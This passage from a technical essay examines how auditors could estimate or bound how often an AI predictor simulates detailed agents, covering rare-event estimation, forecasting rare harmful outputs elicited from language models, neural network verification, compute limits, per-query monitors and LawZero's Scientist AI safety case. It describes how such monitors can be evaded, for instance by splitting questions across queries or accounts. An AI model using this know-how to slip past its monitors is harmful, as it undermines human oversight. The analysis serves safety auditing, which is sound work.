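### Estimating rates too small to sample

A clean ordinary sample can't distinguish a trigger rate of one in a billion from zero unless the auditors run billions of queries. Researchers have found several ways to estimate such rates for a model's outputs. The most widely used is importance sampling, a more general form of the reweighting used for decision questions:

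1. Choose a new distribution R that produces the rare event more often.
2. Run n queries drawn from R.
3. Give each query that produces the event a weight of P(q)/R(q), which corrects for how often R draws it. Give the others zero.
4. Average the weights over all n queries.

Suppose most contracts are routine and only one contract question in 100 is a trigger query, so that the overall rate is one in a million. The auditors run 8,000 queries, half of them ordinary and half about contracts, and find 40 trigger queries. They drew contract questions about 5,000 times as often as users ask them, so each trigger query has a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is

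40 × (1/5,000) / 8,000 = one in a million.

An ordinary sample of 8,000 would almost certainly have contained no trigger queries. The new distribution must give every trigger query some chance of appearing. Otherwise the estimate leaves out part of the true rate, with no sign that anything is missing. Kim and colleagues guard against this by drawing 10% to 50% of their queries from the original distribution, which also keeps any single query from getting a very large weight.

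The work on language models starts with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton used small models with one, two or four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. For each kind of input, they tested methods of estimating how often a model would output a particular token next. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs. They used about 4.3 billion runs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

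Wu and Hilton tried two forms of importance sampling. One uses gradients to find which input tokens make the target output more likely, then raises the probability of those tokens at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that raise the target's score, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. The gradient method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones.

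Both have to find inputs that produce the event, and for some possible events nobody can find one. Wu and Hilton mention a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating outputs as random.

Activation extrapolation tries to use this. The researchers record the network's final activations on 65,536 ordinary inputs and split each activation into two parts: how far it points towards the target token, and everything else. They then combine every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and count how many would produce the target. This works if the two parts are independent. The method, called quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling.

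That ranking depended on a correction that an auditor couldn't make. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero, which has an infinite penalty under the scoring rule they used, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the scoring rule with one that needs no such adjustment. For a true rate r and an estimate e, the penalty is

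∫ from r to e of (t − r)(t + c)^(−α) dt.

The small constant c keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets the penalty for guessing too low relative to guessing too high. At α = 1.5, the penalty for guessing ten times too low is about the same as for guessing ten times too high. At α = 2, it is almost five times as large. A further weight makes the same relative error count about equally for common and rare events.

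Parulekar and Liu also tested a multilevel method, which replaces one very unlikely event with a series of likelier ones:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the network's final activations on ordinary inputs, and start with a population of 2,000 activations.
2. Score each activation by how close the target token comes to being the model's choice.
3. Set a threshold that about 40% of the population passes, discard the rest, and replace them with copies of those that passed.
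4. Move each copy at random, in a way that follows the fitted distribution but never drops below the threshold.
5. Repeat with higher thresholds until the model would choose the target, then multiply the shares that passed at each level.

If 40% pass each time, about 23 levels are enough to reach a probability of one in a billion.

On the four-layer model with α = 1.5, the multilevel method had an average penalty of 28, compared with 47 for QLD and several hundred for both forms of importance sampling. With α = 2, QLD did better, with a penalty of 857 compared with 4,547 for the multilevel method. QLD tends to overestimate, while the multilevel method's estimates are closer on average but sometimes far too low. An auditor who wants to show that a rate is small should worry more about underestimates, so QLD is the safer choice, although it overestimates most for the rarest events.

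The multilevel method's large misses seem to come from the fitted distribution. In a test on 12 targets with inputs made of hexadecimal characters, its estimate was at least a thousand times too low for one target. When Parulekar and Liu replaced the distribution with an ordinary bell curve, which makes extreme activations rarer, the estimates were that low for 11. The method also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD. Some of the measured differences are uncertain, because a true probability of one in a billion is measured from only about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs. After they removed the least certain targets, the multilevel method no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

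### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A system that chooses its words at random may behave differently each time it receives the same query. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one run of it produces a given behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger set of queries. They convert each probability p into a score,

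ψ = −log(−log p),

because extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of queries increases. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻³, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻². The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −3 to −2. The method predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to −1.33 for 10,000 and −0.89 for 100,000. The riskiest queries would then have elicitation probabilities of about 5% and 13%, although no query in the test exceeded 1%.

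Jones and colleagues tried this on four Claude models from 2024, using questions intended to draw out instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the worst query would be in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues' forecasts are useful, but they were still off by a factor of about 50 on average. They never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. They also drew the test and the larger set from the same distribution, so the results don't show what happens when users start asking different questions.

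Measuring elicitation probabilities can take many runs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To reduce the number of samples needed, they altered the model's activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the answers as in importance sampling. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Harmless changes of wording sometimes shifted the estimate by several orders of magnitude.

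The same could happen with refinement. If the Explainer in Scientist AI proposes statements at random, it might propose some about the chair's beliefs on one run of the contract question and some about the operator's finances on the next. The 3/n bound still holds if the test runs are random in the same way as live ones, but it then limits the share of runs that cause refinement. A single clean run is weak evidence about that query, and the result for one wording may not hold for another.

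### Estimating D(q) instead of an output

All of these methods estimate how often a model produces some output. Auditors would have to change several parts of them to estimate how often D(q) reaches the threshold.

Eshra and colleagues' method may be the easiest to adapt. It's a multilevel method like Parulekar and Liu's, but it searches among prompts instead of activations and needs only a score for each response. They started with 1,000 prompts, kept the 10% with the longest responses, generated 900 variations whose responses were at least as long, and repeated. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would reach 20,000 tokens on about 3 in 10,000 of their prompts. The harbour auditors could use D(q) as the score and set levels at 3, 6, 9 and 12. If one query in ten passes each level, the trigger rate is one in 10,000, and the auditors would need about 3,700 queries to estimate it. An ordinary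 sample of that size would probably contain no trigger queries.

This only works if D(q) rises gradually. In the earlier example with a higher penalty for detail, modelling the chair alone wasn't worthwhile but modelling all five board members was. D(q) might then jump from 0 to 14, leaving the auditors no intermediate levels to follow. They could try a score that rises sooner, such as the estimated benefit of refinement or the amount of reasoning about named people, but that would help only if trigger queries score highly on it.

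Measuring the score also takes far more compute than counting tokens. Altering twenty items for each of five board members across 3,700 queries would take 370,000 extra runs. The auditors would probably use a probe for the lower levels and run the slower test only on queries near the threshold. The gradient-based searches could also use the probe, because its output changes smoothly with the activations, whereas a count of passed items has no gradient.

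Activation extrapolation is appealing because it doesn't require finding a trigger query, but it would need the biggest changes. Wu and Hilton could work out the next token from one set of final activations, but the chair's beliefs and aims may be spread over many layers and words of the query. The auditors would need to model how all those activations vary together. They would also risk counting detailed agents in artificial activations that no real query could produce.

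Importance sampling also needs the probability of each query under ordinary use, and no formula gives this for real users' questions. Wu and Hilton suggest using a separate generative model as the input distribution. The city could train one on its query logs, but the estimate would then apply to the queries that model generates, and the auditors would again have to ask how far those differ from real use.

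Auditors could instead forecast by plotting the highest D(q) against the number of queries, which seems simpler, but the forecast would cover only the kinds of query they sampled. Suppose the highest D(q) is 1 among the first 100 queries, 2 among the first 1,000 and 3 among all 10,000. With the number of queries on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through these points predicts that D(q) won't reach 12 until 10¹³ queries. If all the sampled queries were about ferries, that prediction applies only to increasingly unusual ferry questions. One query in 10,000 may still concern a contract and score 14, and the ferry scores would give no sign of it.

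These estimates would also be hard to check. Wu and Hilton could check theirs against 4.3 billion runs, but nobody could apply the slower test to billions of queries. The auditors could realistically check an estimate only where trigger queries are common enough to count directly, perhaps down to one in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only in the range where they compared their method with direct sampling. If the harbour auditors estimated a trigger rate of one in a billion, that would be six orders of magnitude below the lowest rate at which anyone had checked the method.

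## Claims about every possible query

If even one detailed model of the chair is unacceptable, a low rate is not enough, and the city needs the family claim, which is that D(q) < τ for every query q in a stated family. One confirmed trigger query refutes this claim, and testing can establish it only if every query in the family is run and found clean.

### How many queries there are

If the predictor has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different queries exactly 100 tokens long is

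50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

A machine that had run a billion billion queries a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10³⁶ of them. Most of the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token queries are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to run. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ queries, and there are far more possibilities for longer text such as a draft contract. To make a claim about every free-text query, auditors need a proof that covers enormous numbers of queries at once.

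### What verifiers can prove

A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a network has some property for every input in a region or to find an input that violates the property. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once you know which units are passing their numbers on, the rest is simple algebra, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

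Many cases are easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. They proved, for instance, that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Checking all 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 10⁹⁰, would have been infeasible, but their method could ignore many of the units.

Faster verifiers calculate a range that is sure to contain every possible output, but the range can be too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. If a and b each lie between −1 and 1, then a + b and a − b each lie between −2 and 2. A verifier that treats these two expressions as unrelated concludes that their sum lies between −4 and 4, but the sum is 2a, which lies between −2 and 2. These errors build up from layer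 to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used the cruder method for part of a calculation, the bounds moved by up to 6 on a four-layer network and by up to 792 on a six-layer one. If the range is too wide to settle the question, the verifier can split the problem into smaller cases, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

An annual competition gives a fair idea of the scale that verifiers work at. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the same sizes for these networks in both years:

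| Network | Parameters | Numbers in each input |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| Two image-classifying transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The competition offered these networks as tests, but some teams skipped the transformers or VGGNet-16, so the table doesn't show what verifiers proved. The transformers are the closest in design to a language model, and the team that proposed them deliberately kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The task was to show that the label stays the same when every colour value in one image changes by at most 1/255.

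Parameter count isn't the only obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with about a billion weights by dividing it between two graphics processors, but the network had only one hidden layer. The tools may improve quickly, since the runner-up in 2026 was a verifier that two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

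The harbour auditors face a further difficulty because D(q) isn't an output of the network. They could attach their probe to the network and try to prove that the probe's reading stays low for every query in a region, but that proof wouldn't rule out detailed agents that the probe misses.

### When a failed search is informative

Without a proof, auditors can deliberately search for trigger queries. If they find none, they know for certain only that this search failed, and trigger queries may still exist. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) rejects the inference that other kinds of failure don't exist because a search found none, since it "confuses failure of a heuristic search with a universal quantifier".

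A failed search can still be good evidence if it would probably have found a trigger query had one existed. Suppose the auditors give a family of queries a 50% chance of containing a trigger query, and their search finds planted trigger queries 80% of the time. A failed search lowers that chance to about 17%. To justify the 80%, they need to plant several kinds of trigger query, have people search without knowing what they are looking for, and record how the number found grows with effort. If the searchers were still finding new planted cases in the last week, the real search was probably too short. The highest score found is also worth reporting, because a search that never got above D(q) = 3 is more reassuring than one that reached 11, provided the score rises gradually.

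The starting probability matters just as much. If the auditors were 99.9% sure beforehand that a trigger query existed, the same failed search would leave them 99.5% sure. They have a good argument for starting that high when the family includes all possible queries.

### A query that contains an agent

Suppose a user writes a short program that simulates an invented board member. It stores the member's beliefs and aims, changes them as four colleagues speak, and prints a vote. The user pastes the program into a query and asks how likely it is to print "approve". The argument against an unrestricted claim is then:

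1. A query can contain any program that fits within the length limit, including one that simulates a detailed agent.
2. A predictor that is accurate on every query must be right about what each of these programs prints.
3. For some of the programs no shortcut exists, so the predictor has to do work equivalent to running them.
4. Work equivalent to running a detailed agent includes tracking its beliefs, aims and reasoning, so D(q) ≥ τ.

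If all four steps hold, a predictor cannot be accurate on every query and also compute no detailed agent on any query.

With τ at 12, the argument hardly needs step 3. Suppose the program approves a contract only if the member holds fourteen particular beliefs, and the member holds them all. A predictor that is right about this program, and about every version of it with one belief reversed, has to take all fourteen into account. An auditor who altered the predictor's representation of any one of them should see the answer change as predicted, so the query would score 14. A checklist like this is clearly not a mind, which suggests that 12 is a low threshold if the worry is about rich simulations of people. The city could raise τ to several hundred, but then it would matter whether shortcuts exist.

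The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its state at step n is to go through all the steps before it. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that this definition is fragile, because a calculation might avoid those exact steps by following similar ones. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, offer a definition that allows for this, and prove that no calculation of an irreducible process's nth state can be faster than the simulation. Their definition helps the argument because a network would never run the pasted program line by line. It would take roughly similar steps, which would probably still include something that stands for each belief.

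Zwirn and Delahaye's result applies to processes that meet their definition, but it doesn't show that a program simulating a board member meets it. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that Wolfram seems to leave open whether irreducibility means that no shortcut exists or only that none is known. For an audit, the second meaning is nearly enough, because a predictor can't use a shortcut it hasn't learned. However, it may have learned some that the auditors don't know about.

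A hard query doesn't necessarily produce a detailed agent either. The invented member might approve the contract only if some 300-digit number is prime. The predictor would then have to do a lot of arithmetic, but it could ignore everything else about the member, and D(q) might be 2. The argument requires a program in which the predictor can't skip the member's own reasoning, and the user can choose such a program.

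Step 2 is the weakest, because no real predictor is accurate on every query. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that some problems can be solved with more computing time but not with less. A transformer's computing time per pass is limited and grows roughly with the square of its input length, as *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) sets out. *Hallucination Stations* (2025) goes too far when it concludes from this that a language model "will unavoidably hallucinate" if a prompt contains a task whose computing time grows with the cube of its size or faster. The theorem guarantees that some problems are out of reach once they are large enough, not that a model fails on small ones. A system can also write out more reasoning, or say that it doesn't know. But the theorem does rule out a predictor with a fixed time limit that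 gets every pasted program right.

The argument therefore applies only to programs that the predictor can follow, which may be few for some models. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) gave models formal-language problems that ordinary programs solve perfectly in under a millisecond. The models took seconds to minutes, and they tended to do worse when they reasoned for longer. A city could truthfully claim that its predictor never simulates long agent programs because it is bad at following them, but it would have to withdraw the claim when it installed a better predictor. A capable model can already follow a checklist of fourteen beliefs.

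### Shortcuts, uncertainty and what counts as simulation

The unrestricted claim requires a shortcut for every agent program, including programs deliberately written so that every belief affects the vote. One of several defenses of the claim is that shortcuts are common, as in the earlier comparison with the sine function. The predictor can use any shortcut it has, but that doesn't show that every program has one.

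A better reply is that the predictor doesn't have to work out the answer. Bengio and colleagues don't assume that their Predictor will work out everything that follows logically from its information, since that can take a lot of computation. It may give a probability of 0.5 to a statement that is already settled, which reflects how little it has worked out. For the pasted program, this gives an expected squared error of 0.25, whereas running the program would have given zero. This resolves the conflict only by giving up accuracy on some queries.

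The test behind D(q) gives the same result whether or not equivalent work is called simulation. An item counts if altering the stored belief changes the vote as predicted. Someone could deny that a predictor following a program's instructions one by one models a board member, on the grounds that a Python interpreter running a chess program doesn't play chess. That would change how the word "model" is used, but not which items count. The reasons for wanting to rule out detailed agents don't depend on the word either. If a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person has moral standing, it presumably has it whether or not somebody else wrote the instructions.

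A narrower version of this reply is reasonable. The city could claim that its predictor builds no detailed agents except those that a user has written out in full. It would then have to define "written out in full", because a user who pastes in the chair's letters and voting record has supplied much of the detail about the chair but not all of it. The city should also say where the system ends. If the Scaffold hands the program to an ordinary interpreter and reads off the result, the detailed agent runs outside the predictor but still inside the system.

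So the unrestricted claim is almost certainly false of any predictor that follows instructions well. To make a true claim about every query, the city has to restrict the queries, limit the computation or refuse to answer some of them.

### Restricting the query family

The web form described earlier, with twelve ferry routes and a year of dates, allows 4,380 queries. The auditors can test them all, even with the slow test, which takes 87,600 runs to alter twenty items for one agent in every query. If every score stays below 12, the city can make a claim about every query the form allows, subject only to errors in the test.

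The family grows quickly as the form becomes more useful. Four more menus with ten options each would bring it to 43.8 million queries, which the auditors could perhaps screen with a probe but not with a slower test. Setting a maximum length for free text doesn't help much. Bengio and colleagues define their Predictor over a fixed family of queries of bounded length, but even a bound of 100 tokens leaves about 10⁴⁷⁰ queries.

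The form can be used to answer ferry questions with no loss of accuracy, but it can't be used to answer any other questions, including those about the board.

This kind of claim usually fails because the real family of queries is larger than the one the claim describes. If the system adds the day's headlines to each query, the same route and date will produce a different query every morning, and the auditors tested none of the new ones. If a headline reports a ferry fire, the predictor may model a frightened resident in detail. If the city instead accepts free text and uses a filter to admit only questions about ferries, the family is every query the filter admits, including those it admits by mistake. The claim should define the family by the code that enforces it rather than by a description such as "ferry questions".

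### Limiting the computation

If simulating a detailed agent takes at least a certain amount of computation, a predictor limited to less than that can't simulate one, whatever the query contains. This argument is attractive because it would cover free text, pasted programs and questions nobody has thought of.

The total work in one pass is a poor limit because a user can increase it by pasting in more text. The number of reasoning tokens is a poor measure too. *LLM Complexity* (2026) ran five models on twelve algorithmic tasks and found little relation between the number of tokens used and a task's worst-case difficulty. A cap of 1,000 tokens might cut off a wordy answer about timetables but still allow a model of the chair that uses few tokens.

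*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a more useful measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, each depending on the one before, that a system can carry out between readable steps. To reason for longer than this, the system has to go through a step people can read, such as its written reasoning. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a version that auditors can work out before the system is trained, from its architecture, its training recipe and the way it will run. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the result, which is useful when a claim must still hold after the system is updated.

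Opaque serial depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Gemma 4, a conventional language model, with a related model that produces a whole block of text at once and refines it repeatedly. The upper bound on opaque serial depth was 21,235 for Gemma 4. For the related model, it was 608,016 if people can't read the intermediate drafts and 23,571 if they can.

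Any of these figures is far too high to rule out a detailed agent under the present definition. The checklist of fourteen beliefs needs only a few successive steps, because a network can consider them all at once. A depth limit therefore can't limit how many of the chair's beliefs the predictor tracks at the same time, though it could support a claim about long chains of reasoning, such as "the predictor never works through more than 50,000 successive steps of anyone's thinking without writing some of it down".

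A limit on computation per query that is low enough to rule out detailed simulation of people would also block most of what makes the predictor useful. For example, if all five members in a vote are toss-ups, the forecast would stay at one half. The limit can also fail without anyone noticing, because the weights may store the results of reasoning that the network would otherwise have to carry out, and software around the predictor can chain many short computations into a long one.

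### Checking each query and declining some

The city could instead test the computation behind each query as it runs and return no prediction if the simulation becomes too detailed. *Nonperson predicate* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes the classic form of such a check, meant to stop an advanced AI from accidentally running computations that are people. The check examines a potential computation and returns either "Don't know" or "Definitely not a person". It may return "Don't know" for any number of harmless computations, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for one that is a person.

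With a check like this, the city no longer needs to know which queries people will ask. It can claim that D(q) < τ for every query the system answers, and the claim holds for free text if the check never clears a query it should have stopped. A check that stopped every query would also meet that standard, so the city has to report how many queries the check clears.

The probe from earlier is not nearly good enough. It catches 80% of trigger queries and wrongly flags 2% of the others. With a million queries a day, of which 100 are trigger queries about contracts, the city would refuse about 20,000 harmless queries and still let through about 20 detailed models. If a lower cut-off caught 99% of trigger queries but flagged a fifth of the others, the city would refuse about 200,000 queries a day and still miss about one trigger query. The refusals would include nearly all the contract questions,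 where detail improves the forecast most. The system could instead answer those questions with the board's overall approval rate, if it can do so without starting to model anyone.

Timing is the other problem. In Scientist AI, the guardrail decides whether to release an answer after the Predictor has computed it. That is soon enough to keep a modelled agent's aims out of the city's forecasts, but too late if the city wants the agent never to have run. The check then has to work while the predictor is computing, and stop it at a score of 8, say, to leave a margin below 12. It also can't use the slow test to confirm a flag, because altering twenty items means running the query twenty more times, and most of those runs would simulate the chair again.

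The check also can't be right about everything. *Hallucination Stations* adds that for some tasks, checking an answer also takes more computation than a language model has. A check that is quicker than the computation it examines won't be able to decide some cases, and it has to refuse those. Even then, it may clear a computation whose steps each look ordinary, as in Thomas Read's formula, unless it adds up what the steps have to do with one person.

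### Questions the system asks itself

The predictor receives queries from inside the system as well as from users. When Scientist AI reasons, the Explainer proposes statements, and each one goes to the Predictor as a new query. If the Explainer proposes 30 statements in each of ten samples, one user question produces 300 internal queries. The city's logs don't contain these queries, so an audit that samples from the logs doesn't test them separately.

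Some of these queries are compulsory. When a query reports that somebody made a claim, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to consider whether the claim is true. If a user pastes in a letter in which the chair says the operator will walk away, the system must consider whether the operator will do so, even if the user only wanted the date of the vote.

The system also asks about the effects of its own answers. Before it releases a probability q for a statement y in context x, it looks for a value that stays correct once people have seen it:

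q = Q(y | x, do(release q)).

The "do" means that the system treats the release as an action and predicts what follows. If a forecast of crowded ferries would send people to the bus, the forecast has to allow for that. The guardrail then compares the chance of harm if the system releases the answer with the chance if it doesn't. These steps require predicting how people will react, even when the user has asked only about ferry numbers. On a normal day, a general rate of response is probably enough. On the day after a fire, predicting how nervous passengers will take an official forecast may well require a detailed model of a passenger.

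A filter on the web form doesn't check the queries that the system generates internally. A claim about a family of queries has to cover every internal query that the system can generate while answering one of them, and every query that those lead to. If the Explainer can write any sentence, the claim may have to cover nearly every query in the language. The city could restrict the Explainer to a fixed list of statements about weather, timetables and passenger numbers, but this would make its ferry forecasts worse after a fire. Otherwise, the city has to run its check on every internal query.

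An audit also has to add up the results for the internal queries. Thirty internal queries might each involve a different one of the chair's beliefs and score 1, although together they track thirty beliefs. Since D(q) measures everything the system computes while answering the user's query q, the score for that query should be 30 if all thirty beliefs affect the answer. An auditor who tested each call to the Predictor separately would report a maximum of 1.

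The Explainer does the same job during training, so the predictor answers internal queries that no user prompts. A claim about use doesn't cover those queries. Anyone who objects to detailed agents out of concern for the agents themselves should ask for a claim about training as well.

### Series of harmless queries

A user can also collect details about one agent over many queries. Suppose a user asks one question each weekday for three weeks, such as whether the chair trusts the operator or has read clause 14. Each query scores 1, and the Predictor keeps no memory, so the claim that D(q) < 12 for every query remains true. But the user now has fifteen of the chair's beliefs, and can combine them in a spreadsheet or paste them all into a final query. A per-query check might catch the final query if it is a trigger query, but it can't catch the spreadsheet, because combining the beliefs there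 involves no query.

Bengio and colleagues recognise the same problem with harm, since many releases that are each acceptable alone could add up to a larger effect. They say that designers must check or assume that the total stays within bounds, and suggest dividing a fixed allowance of risk among the answers. They leave schemes that reset or accumulate over time to future work.

The city could adapt this by counting how many items about one person it has revealed to each user, and refusing once the count reaches 12. Someone with two accounts could get round the limit, while a reporter with fifteen fair questions about the chair would run into it. Whether the limit is worth having depends on whether the concern is manipulation or simulated people who could act on their own aims. A spreadsheet of fifteen beliefs can help somebody manipulate the chair, but the predictor never ran a simulation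 of that kind to produce it.

### Whether the worst case is the right standard

Security engineers plan for an opponent who looks for the worst input. But most of the city's users want to catch a ferry, and its usual trigger query is an honest question about a vote. A reader could reasonably ask why anyone should judge the predictor by its worst query when no one is looking for that query.

Under a worst-case standard, the program with fourteen beliefs refutes the unrestricted claim even if no user ever submits anything like it. Auditors who take the standard literally will spend their time on strings that nobody would type. They may also push the city into refusing contract questions, which are among the most useful it receives. A rate helps the city plan, for example by letting it estimate how many detailed models to expect in a year.

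But trigger queries may not be random, even if nobody is trying to produce them. Training favours detail wherever it improves answers enough to justify the resources it uses, and the Explainer searches for statements that help. People also ask about the chair most when a vote is close and important, which is when a detailed model is most useful. All of this pushes the system towards trigger queries, so a rate measured in a quiet month may not hold. It is also only a guess that nobody is trying. With a million queries a day, a few people will paste in programs or ask the predictor to think like the chair, if only out of curiosity.

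The choice between a share claim and a worst-case claim should depend on how bad a single event would be. If the city is worried that modelled agents will occasionally distort a forecast, a share claim with a small ε is a sensible standard for ordinary use, because the damage grows with the number of affected answers. If it thinks that one simulation could be a person, or that one modelled AI system could do serious harm through a single answer, even one event a year is too many, and it needs a worst-case claim about a family of queries small enough to enforce. The city can also hold the web form to the worst-case standard and free text to a rate, as long as nobody quotes the claim about the form as if it covered free text.

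## A published safety case and what its guarantees cover

LawZero's 2026 paper on Scientist AI also contains a mathematical safety case, in which Bengio and colleagues offer two main guarantees. The accuracy guarantee is that wrongly confident answers are rare across the queries people ask, and the safety guarantee is that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training might produce. Neither limits what the Predictor computes on the way to an answer, so neither gives a buyer such as the city a guarantee about detailed agents.

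### Wrongly confident answers

The accuracy guarantee compares the Predictor's probability Q(y | x) with the Bayesian posterior given the dataset, Pₙ(y | x). The posterior is the best answer the data support, so it can be wrong if the data are sparse or misleading.

A Predictor has epistemic caution if it rarely expresses confidence that the posterior doesn't share. For a tolerance ρ between 0 and 1, it fails on a query if

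Q > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while Pₙ > ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a contract more than a 95% chance of approval when the posterior is below 90%, or less than a 5% chance when the posterior is above 10%. A Predictor that always answers 50% never fails, so avoiding failure isn't enough to make a Predictor useful.

Bengio and colleagues derive caution from the assumption that, as training continues, errors larger than a shrinking margin δ become vanishingly rare under λₙ, the distribution of queries in use. Every failure of caution involves an error of more than ρ/2, which is five percentage points in the example. Once δ is smaller than ρ/2, every failure is one of the errors that are becoming rare, so the probability of a failure also tends to zero (Proposition 4.14).

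The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The assumption also gives no rate, so nobody can use it to calculate how much training would bring failures below one in 10,000. For a finite amount of training, the paper defines a version in which the probability of a failure is at most ε, which has the same form as the share claim. Even if the city established that ε was one in 10,000, its million daily queries could include 100 overconfident answers. Contract questions are also one in 10,000 queries, so the Predictor could be overconfident on every one of them.

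Bengio and colleagues call the guarantee "distributional" in Remark 4.15 and accept that, after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on some rare queries. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when an experiment reaches conditions nobody had tested.

The claimed guarantees are stronger in the limit of unlimited computation, where the Predictor approaches the posterior on each query in its family. That family could include the pasted board-member program, and a Predictor can get every version of it right only by taking all fourteen beliefs into account. So the closer the Predictor came to the guaranteed accuracy, the more detailed the agents it would have to compute.

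### Training that ignores consequences

The safety guarantee starts from a requirement called consequence invariance. Informally, nothing in training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. This also applies to choosing which saved copy of the network to release, so LawZero couldn't pick the copy whose forecasts had turned out best in use. It could, however, add those outcomes to the dataset for a later Predictor.

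The formal version imagines shuffling the possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if every such shuffle σ satisfies

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁),

where Qₜ is the Predictor after t steps and ν gives the probability of each update. Training then has no way to favour one of two futures that the prior treats alike.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The published forecast influences the chance of each move, so a forecaster could steer the number. Swapping left and right is an allowed shuffle, so an invariant Predictor must treat mirror-image positions alike. If it forecasts a 70% chance of a move to the right at −2, it must forecast a 30% chance of one at +2. It therefore can't steer the number to +3 from both −2 and +2, because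 it would have to push right at both. But Bengio and colleagues point out that invariance doesn't rule out steering the number towards 0, since pushing right at −2 and left at +2 is symmetrical.

Bengio and colleagues require invariance only of the training process, because an untrained network will almost certainly make lopsided errors. They concede that outsiders would find even this requirement hard to test. They first wrote that the Predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions, but by mid-July they had changed this to "is given no stake". The new wording is more accurate, because the requirement limits what training rewards and doesn't directly establish whether the trained network has a stake.

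Consequence invariance also does not discourage detailed models of people, because training still rewards such models whenever they help explain the board's past votes.

### The theorem about dangerous predictors

Training could still produce a harmful Predictor by accident, and the main theorem limits the chance of this. The designers first choose a harmful event H. The guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its answers still raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe over the whole deployment, compared with answering nothing. Suppose A_safe is 1 and H has a 1% chance if the system answers nothing. The Predictor is then dangerous if its answers raise that chance above about 2.7%. These probabilities come from the posterior, so a hazard that the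 data don't reveal doesn't count.

Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. A loss band is a group of Predictors with nearly the same loss. The theorem uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are random.
- C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band.

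Write A for the set of dangerous Predictors, B for a loss band, and νₜ for the probabilities after t steps of training. Theorem 5.26 is that at every step,

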